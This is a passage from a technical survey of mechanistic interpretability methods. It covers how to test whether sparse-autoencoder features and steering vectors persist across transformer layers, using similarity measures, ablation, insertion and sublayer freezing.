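$$\cos\big(d_i^{(A)}, d_j^{(B)}\big) = \frac{d_i^{(A)} \cdot d_j^{(B)}}{\lVert d_i^{(A)} \rVert \, \lVert d_j^{(B)} \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing directions from different layers makes sense because a direction in the residual stream keeps its coordinates unless some layer alters it. The calculation is also cheap, since it needs only the weights of the two SAEs.

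It is less obvious how high a cosine should count as a match. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But a researcher looking for a match picks the candidate with the highest cosine from perhaps 24,576, and the highest among that many random directions would be about 0.15.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for a match at 0.3, three times the average for random pairs of features. By this standard, 86.8% of the layer-0 features in GPT-2 small had no match at layer 1, but only 16.0% of layer-1 features had no match at layer 2. In later transitions, 60–70% of features persisted. In Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the share without a match was 82.8% at the first transition, 51.9% at the second and under 5% later on.

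For GPT-2 small, the layer-0 SAE decomposes the residual stream before the first attention sublayer. The first transition therefore includes the model's first step of combining information from different tokens, so a large change there is unsurprising. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the high figures for later layers show that most features have a loosely similar neighbour at the next layer, but not that their directions stay the same.

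At least within one SAE, features with more similar decoder directions tend to have more similar meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared written explanations of features and found a rank correlation of 0.42 between explanation similarity and decoder cosine similarity. This correlation is moderate, so many pairs of features could have similar directions but different explanations.

Comparing features by their decoder directions also matters because a feature's encoder vector, which determines when it is active, can point in a different direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. In Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's models, the cosine averaged about 0.8 in most of Gemma-2-9B and fell to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below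 the Gemma values at every depth. Two features with similar decoder vectors could therefore respond to different inputs.

Features can fail to match across layers because of SAE training rather than anything the model does, since two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds also learn somewhat different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) paired the features of two such SAEs one to one in an image model and tested whether ablating the two features in a pair separately had similar effects on the model's output. Up to 70% of pairs passed, but decoder cosine similarity did not predict which ones. Anyone reporting that 30% of features vanish between two layers should therefore also measure how many vanish between two seeds at one layer.

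*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that the cosine does not test whether two features are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other, so even a perfect match would not show that one causes the other. Searching for high cosines can also miss real causes, because two earlier features can jointly push the residual stream into the region where a later feature becomes active, even if neither has a direction very similar to the later feature's.

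### Rotation

One way to avoid the noise of SAE training is to name a concept in advance and estimate its direction separately at every layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, did this for 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and urgency, in 29 models. For most concepts he used 250 pairs of sentences, where one sentence expresses the concept and the other is meant not to. The direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations, scaled to length one:

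$$u^{(\ell)} = \frac{\bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)} \rVert}.$$

Henry also measured how well the two groups of sentences separate at each layer, and divided the model's depth into regions around the peaks of that separation. Each concept had an average of 2.21 regions per model. For each region, he computed the absolute cosine between the directions at its first and last layers. The average was 0.285, and 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model were below 0.5.

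Noisy estimates would lower the cosine even if the direction did not rotate. To check this, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and compared the directions estimated from each half at the same layer. The cosine averaged 0.970 in seven models, but was only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B. Henry concedes that he ran the check at the layer of peak separation, where estimates are most reliable, and that the first layer of a region is probably noisier. Even so, noise is unlikely to fully explain the average cosine of 0.285 between layers. If the errors at the two layers are independent, noise alone would produce that average only if two estimates at the first layer had a cosine of about 0.08 with each other.

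The measurements don't establish that one object turns as it moves through the layers, as the word "rotation" suggests. Each $u^{(\ell)}$ is a separate estimate, and a gradual turn would give the same cosines as one direction fading while another grew in its place. At the start of a region, the estimate may partly reflect something else that differs between the sentences, such as particular words. The average also depends on how one draws the regions, because longer regions tend to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53). The largest change across a single layer depends much less on region length. It averaged 0.380, or a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring layers.

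Directions seem steadier once a region ends. The cosine between the direction at a region's last layer and the direction at the next layer averaged 0.828 in the 598 cases where a next layer existed. Henry did not measure whether the direction lasts to the output.

Results like these make directional persistence a poor test of the other senses of persistence. If a concept's direction can change this much while the sentences remain easy to tell apart, a low cosine similarity between its directions in distant layers is weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

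### Matching whole dictionaries

Choosing the nearest neighbour for each feature separately can give one feature at layer 20 several partners at layer 19 and leave others with none. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, instead match two SAEs as wholes. Their method, SAE Match, finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance between decoder directions:

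$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i \big\lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \big\rVert^2 = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i d_i^{(A)} \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)}.$$

Minimising the total squared distance between paired directions is equivalent to maximising their total dot product. Each squared distance is the sum of the two squared lengths minus twice the dot product, and the squared lengths add up to the same total for every pairing. If all the directions have length one, SAE Match therefore maximises the total cosine. Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights in the distance in their main experiments. Decoder weights alone worked about as well, but encoder weights alone worked badly.

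The Gemma Scope SAEs set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and these thresholds grow with the norm of the residual stream. To account for this difference in scale between layers, Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder direction by its threshold and divide the corresponding encoder weights by it. The SAE's output stays the same, but the lengths of the decoder directions reflect the scale of the layer. This step, which they call folding, improved the matches.

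One can match features in distant layers by chaining the pairings, from layer 10 to 11, then 11 to 12, and so on, but errors accumulate. If 90% of matches were right at each step and mistakes were independent, only about 35% of chains would be right throughout ten steps. A one-to-one pairing also gives every feature a partner, even one with no real counterpart, and it cannot represent a feature that splits in two. In both cases, a large squared distance is the only sign that something is wrong.

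Balagansky and colleagues used one language model to describe the features and another to compare the descriptions in each matched pair. In the early layers of Gemma 2, almost no pairs were rated "same", and the share began to rise only after layer 10. But Cho and colleagues, who count a cosine above 0.3 as a match, found that almost every feature in this model has a match at the next layer from layer 2 onwards. The two methods therefore give very different results between layers 2 and 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the low share of "same" ratings mainly to the SAEs, which differ in how many features they activate per token in those layers. They also suspect that early features respond to several unrelated things and are hard to describe.

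Matching descriptions would not establish that a feature's function persists across layers. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them in four models. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' answers to questionnaires but not their choices in gambling tasks. Vectors built from the models' own choices in those tasks did roughly the reverse. The directions that changed questionnaire answers were nearly at right angles to those that changed choices. So vectors that could all reasonably be labelled "risk-taking" had different functions even when added at the same layers.

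### Similarity between activations

Another approach ignores directions and asks whether two features are active on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and computed the correlation

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(z_i^{(\ell)}, z_j^{(\ell+1)}\big)}{\operatorname{sd}\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)\,\operatorname{sd}\big(z_j^{(\ell+1)}\big)}$$

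between the activations $z$ of every pair of features in neighbouring layers. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.95. They had settled on this threshold by looking at random pairs and judging when the descriptions seemed equivalent. One feature related to panic could be followed through six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

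At each layer, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. Cho and colleagues used the same SAEs and found the greatest turnover at the first transition. A strict threshold on correlation and a lenient one on cosine will give different totals, but these results also differ in how turnover changes with depth. One possible explanation is that many early features stay active on the same tokens while their directions change, as in the rotated case. Later features might keep roughly similar directions but become active on different tokens.

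A feature can also seem to disappear because the next SAE did not learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the residual stream that the next SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suggest that such features may have split or merged. Some later features were active almost only when two particular earlier features were both active. For example, a layer-2 feature for mentions of Estonia depended on a layer-1 feature for places in the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonian ones. Calling any of these "the same feature" at two layers would be arbitrary.

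Unlike decoder cosine, correlation uses evidence from actual runs, but it cannot rule out recomputation. Two features that both detect the word "panic" will be active together even if the later one does not depend on the earlier one. Balcells and colleagues ablated a sample of earlier features and found that later features with higher correlations tended to change more, though they call the relationship weak. Correlation is also hard to estimate for rare features. Between layers 4 and 5, about 86% of all pairs were active together ten times or fewer in the 10 million tokens, too few for a reliable correlation.

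### One dictionary for several layers

Training a single SAE on every layer removes the need to match dictionary entries between layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) treats the residual stream at each layer as a separate training example, so each dictionary entry has the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer. These entries are often called latents, because nobody has yet shown that they represent anything. Lawson and colleagues expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward.

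To measure this, they calculated how a latent's activation on one token is spread over the layers. If $z_j(t, \ell)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the share at that layer is

$$p_{j,t}(\ell) = \frac{z_j(t, \ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(t, \ell')}.$$

A latent that is equally active at layers 4 and 5 and inactive elsewhere has half of its total activation at each. Individual latents were active at many layers across many tokens, but on any single token they were often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance of the layer index was about a hundred times larger across pooled tokens than for single tokens.

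A latent can therefore count as "active at layers 3 and 8" when it is active at layer 3 on some tokens and at layer 8 on others, without persisting from one layer to the other in any run. Averages over a dataset are thus unreliable evidence for persistence. The finding leaves open whether features are short-lived, because the SAE keeps only the 32 largest latents for each token and layer. A direction could stay in the residual stream but drop out of the top 32 as others grow. Latents were active at more layers in larger models, where neighbouring layers are also more alike.

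A multi-layer SAE cannot represent a feature that rotates, since each latent has one direction for all layers. A crosscoder can. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, introduced the method. A crosscoder reads the stream at several layers together and produces one list of latents for the token, from which it reconstructs every layer:

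$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^{(\ell)} h_\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_d^{(\ell)} z + b_d^{(\ell)}.$$

Latent $i$ has a single activation $z_i$ but a different decoder direction $d_i^{(\ell)}$ for each layer. The norm of that direction, $\lVert d_i^{(\ell)} \rVert$, measures how much the latent contributes to the reconstruction of layer $\ell$, and researchers have used these norms to judge which layers contain a feature. Large norms at eight layers do not by themselves show that the feature persists through all eight.

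The norms cannot support that conclusion, because different histories can produce the same pattern. Suppose that layer 3 writes one unit of a direction and layers 4 to 6 leave it unchanged. The stream then contains one unit after each of the four layers. The amounts would be the same if each later layer instead erased the direction and rewrote it from another token. If the four layers built the feature jointly, each adding a quarter of a unit, the amounts would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In all three cases, one latent could represent the feature and have large norms at several layers. Rising norms don't reliably indicate joint construction either, because the norm of the whole stream tends to grow with depth.

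Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a further problem with the norms, which is that they do not show which layers a latent depends on. They scored latents on crosscoders trained on eight layers with the ratio

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell s_{i\ell}}{\max_\ell s_{i\ell}},$$

which is 1 if a single layer accounts for everything and 8 if all layers count equally. With the decoder norm as $s_{i\ell}$, the average was above 7. They then took $s_{i\ell}$ to be the relative change in the latent's activation when they replaced layer $\ell$ with zeros in the crosscoder's input. Now the average was about 2. A typical latent contributes to the reconstruction of all eight layers while taking its own value from only one or two.

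Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly miss features that span several layers and instead learn surface patterns such as digits and punctuation. They attribute this to the training objective, which scores each layer separately and doesn't encourage a latent to represent the same thing at different layers. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from shared parts and hides random layers during training. With both changes, the second average roughly doubled. A latent for US states and cities (6.9) and one for negative words such as "regret" (7.0) drew on many layers, while a digit detector scored 1.0.

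However, a low score on this measure is compatible with persistence. If the model carries a feature unchanged through eight layers, each layer contains all the information about it, so a crosscoder can read just one. Hiding layers during training penalises reliance on a single layer, so the wider spread in fmxcoders partly reflects how Demou and colleagues trained them. Their measurements do show that similar decoder norms across layers are no evidence that a latent draws on many layers. Neither score tests whether the model uses the feature at layer 3 to produce the feature at layer 8.

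### Dependence on the dictionary

All of these methods except Henry's examine the model through a trained dictionary, and another dictionary for the same model might give a different answer. Cho and colleagues looked for such differences in what should be an easy case, features that respond to one word and its variants. Such features can be matched across unrelated SAEs by word, without comparing directions. The team ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution from the stream, and measured the effect on the model's logit for that word. They also applied the model's final conversion to logits at the ablated layer, to see whether the word kept roughly its previous rank in the vocabulary. If it did, other features were presumably carrying the same information.

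The largest contrast was between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. After ablation, the word kept its rank for 96–98% of Llama Scope features, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on two of the three Gemma models tested. Cho and colleagues ran Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, and ran no other SAE family on either, so the contrast could come from the models as easily as from the SAEs. In their summary, however, they describe it as a difference between SAE families on the same base model.

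Better evidence comes from two Gemma models for which they had both Gemma Scope and a second family, called BatchTopK.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall in the logit | Features whose word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |

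The choice of dictionary made little difference on Gemma-2-2B but a large one on Gemma-3-1B. Cho and colleagues also compared 627 pairs of features for the same word across both models. Ablating the BatchTopK feature generally affected later layers more than ablating the other feature in the pair.

The gap does not appear to come from the different functions the two families use to determine which features are active. In a smaller comparison that varied only this function, the kind closer to Gemma Scope's had the larger effects, which is the opposite of the pattern between the families. The training data, the size of the dictionary and other details of training remain possible causes. Because of this gap, a researcher who ablates a word's feature in Gemma-3-1B could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model relies on it, depending on which SAE they use.

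### What similarity supports

Similarity evidence is strongest when it combines several of these measures. Suppose that a feature at layer 10 and one at layer 20 have a decoder cosine of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.98, that SAEs from another seed and another family give the same result, and that few random pairs score nearly as high. This would be good evidence that the model represents the same property along nearly the same direction at both layers, on the same tokens. It would establish directional persistence about as well as any evidence can, and would make informational persistence very likely.

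High similarity between an earlier and a later feature does not show whether the model carried the feature forward from layer 10 or erased and recomputed it, or whether later heads read it or ignore it. Low similarity is even less decisive, because the model may have moved the information to another direction, combined two features into one, or kept a feature that the later dictionary happens not to contain. Similarity is most useful for choosing which pairs to test out of the hundreds of millions of possible pairs between the two dictionaries. To test whether the later feature comes from the earlier one, researchers suppress the earlier feature and measure how the later one changes.

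## Interventions that test whether a feature persists

Suppose layer 5 of a model writes 3 units along a direction $d$ that represents "John is the repeated name", and a researcher finds a feature with the same meaning after layer 6. Layer 6 could have done any of the following.

- It leaves $d$ alone.
- It moves whatever it finds along $d$ to an orthogonal direction $e$.
- It tops $d$ back up to 3 units from another source, such as an earlier token. When 3 units are already there, it adds nothing.

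The researcher first compares the feature's direction after layer 5 with its direction after layer 6. Then they ablate $d$ after layer 5 by subtracting the 3 units, and run layer 6. If layer 6 does not write to $d$, the later feature vanishes because nothing replaces what the researcher removed. If layer 6 moves the signal from $d$ to $e$, the feature along $e$ also vanishes because there is no signal to move. If layer 6 adds whatever is missing along $d$, it adds 3 units, and the later feature is as strong as before.

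| What layer 6 does | Cosine between layers | Later feature after ablating $d$ at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves $d$ alone | 1 | vanishes (0 units) |
| Moves $d$ to $e$ | 0 | vanishes (0 units) |
| Tops $d$ up to 3 | 1 | survives (3 units) |

Similarity and descent can therefore each occur without the other, but in the last row, ablating $d$ cannot show whether the 3 units after layer 6 came from layer 5. In the unmodified run they all did, because layer 6 adds nothing. The other source contributes only when the researcher removes layer 5's units. However, a layer that always erases $d$ and writes 3 fresh units from the other source would also leave 3 units with and without the ablation, even though none of them would come from layer 5.

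### Removing the earlier feature

With SAE features, the removal test has three steps. The researcher runs the model and records the activation of the later feature on some token. They run it again and subtract the earlier feature from the residual stream. Then they measure the later feature again. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, score the result as

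$$\text{activation change} = 1 - \frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}},$$

where $z$ is the activation of the later feature. If it falls from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75, and if the feature switches off, the score is 1.

A score of 1 can exaggerate the dependence in SAEs with thresholds, like Gemma Scope's. If the threshold is 2 and the reading falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the feature switches off even though the reading fell by less than 10%. Reporting the reading before the threshold is applied as well would show how small the drop was.

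If removing an earlier feature greatly changes a later feature's activation, the later feature depends on the earlier one for the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the two represent the same thing. For example, a feature for "John is the repeated name" must depend on earlier features for "this token is John", so removing those would switch it off.

Two studies of transformers trained on gene activity in single cells show how widespread such dependence can be. One of them, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), ablated 4,065 SAE features at layer 5, one at a time, and looked for changes in every feature at layers 6, 11 and 17. It used 20 cells and counted a change if it was fairly consistent and larger than half a standard deviation. On average, ablating a feature changed 343 later features, and only 8 of the ablated features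 had no effect on any. An effect on a later feature is therefore not enough to show that the earlier feature persists as that later one.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) followed the effects of layer-0 features across more layers. Removing one feature significantly changed 200 to 215 features in each of the next five layers, and still changed 58 at layer 17. The paper concludes that the model carries and transforms early information instead of deriving it again at each layer. The counts support long-range dependence, but they don't show whether the features that changed at layer 17 contain the same information as the removed feature.

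Removing one feature can disturb many later features, so the test needs a control. The simplest control subtracts a random direction of the same length at the same place, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This control may be weak. One hypothesis, in *finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, is that models suppress random perturbations because these produce only weak interference along many feature directions, whereas a perturbation along one feature is concentrated. If so, removing almost any real feature might have a larger effect than the random control. A more demanding control removes a near match, another feature that is active on the same token and whose direction is almost as similar to the later feature's.

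A small change after removal is harder to interpret. The later feature may be unrelated to the earlier one, or other components may have compensated for the removal (self-repair). The SAE may also have split one feature between two dictionary entries, so removing one leaves the other. Removing several candidates together can expose self-repair or splitting, just as an OR gate's output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

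### Flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues built the removal test into a method for tracing features through a whole model. Starting from a feature in the residual stream after some layer, they look backwards at three places: the stream before that layer, the output of its attention sublayer and the output of its MLP. At each place $P$, they take the dictionary entry with the most similar decoder direction. If $f$ is the target's direction, $d_k^{(P)}$ are the directions at $P$, and all have length one, the match and its score are

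$$j = \arg\max_k \, f \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad s^{(P)} = \max_k \, f \cdot d_k^{(P)}.$$

Several features can share the same match, whereas SAE Match pairs features one to one. The three scores suggest where the target came from, and each layer has its own cut-offs for "high" and "low" scores.

| Score in the previous stream | Scores in the MLP and attention outputs | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
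| high | both low | translated (carried over from the previous layer) |
| high | at least one high | processed (an existing feature that a sublayer changed) |
| low | at least one high | newborn (a sublayer created it) |
| low | both low | unexplained by similarity |

Repeating the match from layer to layer gives a flow graph, a proposed map of how the feature develops across layers. Laptev and colleagues mainly used Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features, and trained their own SAEs for the attention outputs.

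They first checked which matches were active at the same time as their targets, using four collections of text. In the most common case, none of the three matches was active, which they suggest could be due to sporadic activations or matching errors. The results also varied with context. The same feature could seem to come from the attention sublayer on one token and from both attention and the previous stream on another, so a feature doesn't have a single origin in this scheme.

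The removal test used 35 texts, five tokens from each, and up to 25 active features per token at layers 6, 12 and 18. It excluded features with no active match, which were the largest group. Removing the top match switched off the target much more often than removing a match chosen at random from the top five. Since the random choice is sometimes the top match, the comparison probably understates the gap.

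However, the top match is by definition the one whose direction overlaps most with the target's. Subtracting it would therefore lower the target's reading more than subtracting the fourth-best match, even if no sublayer's output changed in response. For matches in the MLP output, the subtraction itself accounts for the whole effect, because the MLP is the last sublayer in its layer and nothing runs between its output and the target. A stricter control would subtract an artificial vector that has the same overlap but doesn't correspond to any feature.

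The results are more informative for targets with several active matches, because a single earlier feature does not adequately explain these targets. Removing one match had less effect when others were active, and Laptev and colleagues usually had to remove all of them to switch off the target. When they removed the match in the previous stream, the target switched off about as often as the active match in the MLP or attention output did. This suggests that the sublayer was using the earlier feature as an input.

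In many cases, a target with no active matches left was as likely to stay active as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign of causal links that their method misses, such as links to other tokens. They also saw new matches appear in the attention output after they removed a feature from the MLP output. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so the removal could not have affected attention in the same layer, and they treat these cases as sporadic. Such cases suggest some noise in the measurement.

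The experiment tests links across a single layer, but a flow graph can run from layer 0 to layer 25. Even if all 25 links hold, the last feature may not depend on the first, because a layer in between might compensate for an earlier change. Testing the whole chain requires removing the first feature and measuring the effect on the last.

One of Laptev and colleagues' flow graphs traces a layer-24 feature about particle physics back to features about experiments and abstract physics. The layer-7 feature in this graph has a score of 0.30 with the previous residual stream and 0.82 with the MLP output. At layer 17, the scores are 0.48 and 0.79. Laptev and colleagues classify both features as processed, so they keep the graph whole. But in one of their steering experiments, they cut graphs wherever the score with the previous stream fell below 0.5, which would split this graph into three.

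In a steering experiment that used the graphs to choose features, removing related features across several layers suppressed scientific topics better than editing one layer. This supports using the graphs to choose which features to edit, but it is weak evidence that the later features descend from the earlier ones, because removing several unrelated features that each promote scientific topics could have the same effect.

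### Inserting the earlier feature

The reverse test adds the earlier feature to a run in which it is absent and checks whether the later feature appears. In the worked example, inserting 3 units of $d$ after layer 5 produces 3 units of $d$ after layer 6 if layer 6 leaves $d$ unchanged, and 3 units of $e$ if it moves the signal from $d$ to $e$.

Insertion can also distinguish between the two layers that removal could not. Suppose the other source contains no repeated name, so the amount of $d$ computed from it is 0 units. A layer that only tops $d$ up leaves the inserted 3 units in place, while a layer that erases $d$ and rewrites it from the other source returns it to 0. Both removal and insertion are therefore worth running, even when the first result seems clear.

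If the later feature appears, the layers in between can produce it from the earlier one. They may not do so on ordinary inputs, where the earlier feature might be weaker or the later one might have another cause. If the later feature doesn't appear, it may need a second earlier feature, like the Estonia feature that Balcells and colleagues found.

A steering vector is a kind of inserted feature, and comparing steered and unsteered runs shows what becomes of it. At a later layer $\ell$, the shift that steering causes is

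$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{steered}} - h_\ell^{\text{clean}}.$$

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used this to study vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained a vector $s_\ell$ separately for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Vectors at many layers gave similar improvements. One explanation could be that an early layer's vector turns into a later layer's vector as it passes through the model, so they all use the same mechanism.

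To test this, Sinii and colleagues compared the shift on each token with the average shift at that layer and with the vector trained for that layer. In the Qwen model, the cosine with the average shift was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection. It fell with distance but stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the late layers. So the shifts on different tokens kept a common direction, but their cosine with the vector trained for the later layer quickly fell to near zero.

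An early vector therefore doesn't become the vector that training would have found at the later layer. However, the residual stream at layer 20 could still contain most of $s_{10}$ even if $s_{10}$ and $s_{20}$ are orthogonal. Neither comparison measures how much of $s_{10}$ remains.

Different directions can also have the same function. Sinii and colleagues tested this by training replacement vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance, which suggests that the direction matters. They conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. Yet most of the vectors had similar effects at the end of the model, where the average shifts from every injection layer except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another.

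### Predicting the transported shift

Even if a shift changes direction as it moves through the layers, where it ends up might still be predictable. *Steering Awareness* tested this in Gemma-2-9B after fine-tuning the model to report when someone had injected a vector and to name the concept. The fine-tuning used 500 concepts, and half of the data was ordinary instruction-following examples. The injection was at layer 28, and the final layer was 41.

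The researchers fitted an affine map, which multiplies the injected vector $v$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$\hat\Delta_{41} = A v + b.$$

They fitted $A$ and $b$ on 140 concepts and tested the map on 28 others. The predicted shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real ones, compared with 0.44 for rescaling $v$ alone and 0.31 for a constant shift. Each vector has thousands of entries, so many maps would fit the 140 training concepts perfectly, and the map should therefore be judged on the held-out concepts.

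The baseline of 0.31 is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. The best constant prediction is the average shift over the training concepts. In a separate analysis of 18 held-out concepts, the real shifts had a cosine of about 0.75 with the direction of that average at layer 41. A difference between the two analyses may explain the gap. If 0.75 is the fairer figure for a constant prediction, the affine map improves on it much less than the reported baselines suggest.

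The paper describes the change as a rotation towards a shared direction, which the model then uses to report an injection. A strict rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so it could not make vectors for different concepts converge. The matrix $A$ must also shrink some of the differences between them, or the constant $b$ must outweigh those differences.

The researchers then injected the predicted shift directly at layer 41, bypassing the layers in between. The model reported an injection with probability 0.503, almost identical to the 0.502 from ordinary steering at layer 28. Injecting the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, and random noise of the same length gave 0.309. So the predicted shift, unlike the original vector, contains what the model needs to report an injection.

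The result is evidence about detection, and weaker evidence about whether the injected concept persists. For "anger", the transported shift suppressed the concept and strongly raised the score for "Yes". Information that something was injected can persist even if some of the information identifying the concept is lost.

Fine-tuning also affects how far the finding generalises. An affine map predicted the shifts with a cosine of 0.83 with the fine-tuned weights on and 0.79 with them off, so the original model also seems to transport injected vectors roughly linearly. But injecting the shift predicted for the original model did not make the fine-tuned model report an injection, so training apparently changed where the vectors end up. Neither measurement shows that features the model computes itself would be transported in the same way as injected vectors.

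### Freezing the sublayers in between

Removing or inserting a feature shows that a change at one layer affects a later layer, but not whether the residual stream carried the change there directly. To test this, a researcher can repeat the intervention while holding the outputs of the sublayers in between at their values from the unmodified run, so that the change can travel only through the residual stream.

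Freezing every sublayer has a result that one can calculate in advance. Let $\Delta_{10}$ be the change a researcher makes at layer 10, and let $\delta a_k$ and $\delta m_k$ be the resulting changes in the attention and MLP outputs of layer $k$. Then

$$\Delta_{20} = \Delta_{10} + \sum_{k=11}^{20} (\delta a_k + \delta m_k).$$

If all the sublayers between layers 10 and 20 are frozen, their outputs don't change, so the change made at layer 10, $\Delta_{10}$, reaches layer 20 unaltered. The dot product of $\Delta_{10}$ and the later feature's encoder vector then gives the passive part of the effect on that feature's reading, without another run. Subtracting the passive part from the effect measured in the ordinary removal test gives the active part, which comes from sublayers that responded to the change.

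In the worked example, the frozen test separates all three cases. If layer 6 does not change $d$, removing the earlier feature eliminates the later one whether or not the layer is frozen, so the stream carries the feature passively. If layer 6 moves the signal from $d$ to $e$, the feature along $e$ disappears when the layer runs but stays at 3 units when it is frozen, because the frozen layer still writes its usual output. If layer 6 restores the signal along $d$, the later feature remains when the layer runs but disappears when it is frozen, which reveals the compensation that hid the link in the removal test.

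Here too, a layer that erases and rewrites $d$ gives the same results as one that tops it up. Its two updates, −3 and +3, cancel in the unmodified run, so the frozen layer makes no net change to $d$. The researcher would have to examine the updates separately to distinguish the two cases. Freezing can also create states that the model never produces. If layer 6 normally moves the signal out of $d$, the frozen layer still subtracts 3 units when the signal is already gone, which leaves the stream at −3 along $d$.

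Freezing only some of the sublayers helps show which ones process a steering vector. Sinii and colleagues tested this with the vector for the second-to-last layer, which passes through only the last layer. Adding the vector after the last layer's attention sublayer is equivalent to freezing attention, since attention then runs on the unsteered stream. This kept over half of the accuracy gain in the Qwen model and about 70% in Llama. Adding the vector after the whole layer, so that the MLP could not respond either, reduced the gain to about that of a vector trained for the last layer. Most of the processing therefore took place in the MLP.

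In the Qwen model, the rest of the gain came from one attention head. Adding the vector only to the input that determines what this head copies, and not to the inputs that determine which tokens it attends to, restored the full effect. Because every position received the same vector and a head's attention weights sum to one, the head added the same transformed copy of the vector regardless of which tokens it attended to. The effect therefore didn't depend on changing how information moved between tokens.

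*Steering Awareness* found a larger role for attention. The researchers froze attention outputs at their clean values over more and more layers after the injection, while the MLPs kept running. The table shows the probability of reporting an injection for three concepts.

| Layers with frozen attention | Anger | Fear | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.498 | 0.520 |
| 29–30 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.387 |
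| 29–34 | 0.512 | 0.461 | 0.365 |
| 29–37 | 0.482 | 0.434 | 0.332 |
| 29–41 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.332 |
| No injection | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

Averaged over the three concepts, freezing attention in two layers removed about 40% of the rise caused by the injection, and freezing it in all thirteen removed about 90%. Results varied by concept, and for "fear", freezing two layers slightly raised the probability. When the researchers let attention respond in layers 29 and 30 but blocked the injected vector from travelling further, the probability returned to its baseline. The effect needed both the vector in the stream and attention responses across many layers, so passive carrying alone cannot explain it.

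### Whether later layers use it for the same purpose

A later feature can be computed from an earlier one and still serve a different purpose. In the task with Mary and John, heads after layer 10 might use the feature "John is the repeated name" to avoid answering "John", while heads after layer 20 might use it to choose a pronoun. To test functional persistence, a researcher has to intervene on the later feature alone and study what depends on it.

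Editing the feature's content should change the model's output to match. Changing the feature at layer 20 from "John is repeated" to "Mary is repeated" should make the model avoid "Mary". If the edit only makes the model less certain of both names, the later layers may not be using the feature in the proposed way. The researcher should also give the edited value to one head at a time to find which heads respond, then check that those heads lower the score of the repeated name. Making the same edit at layer 10, but only for the heads that use the feature before layer 20, shows what the earlier feature does.

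Those two edits should then have similar effects across many kinds of prompts, including ones where avoiding a repeated name would be wrong. Agreement on one task is not enough, because different functions can improve the same score.

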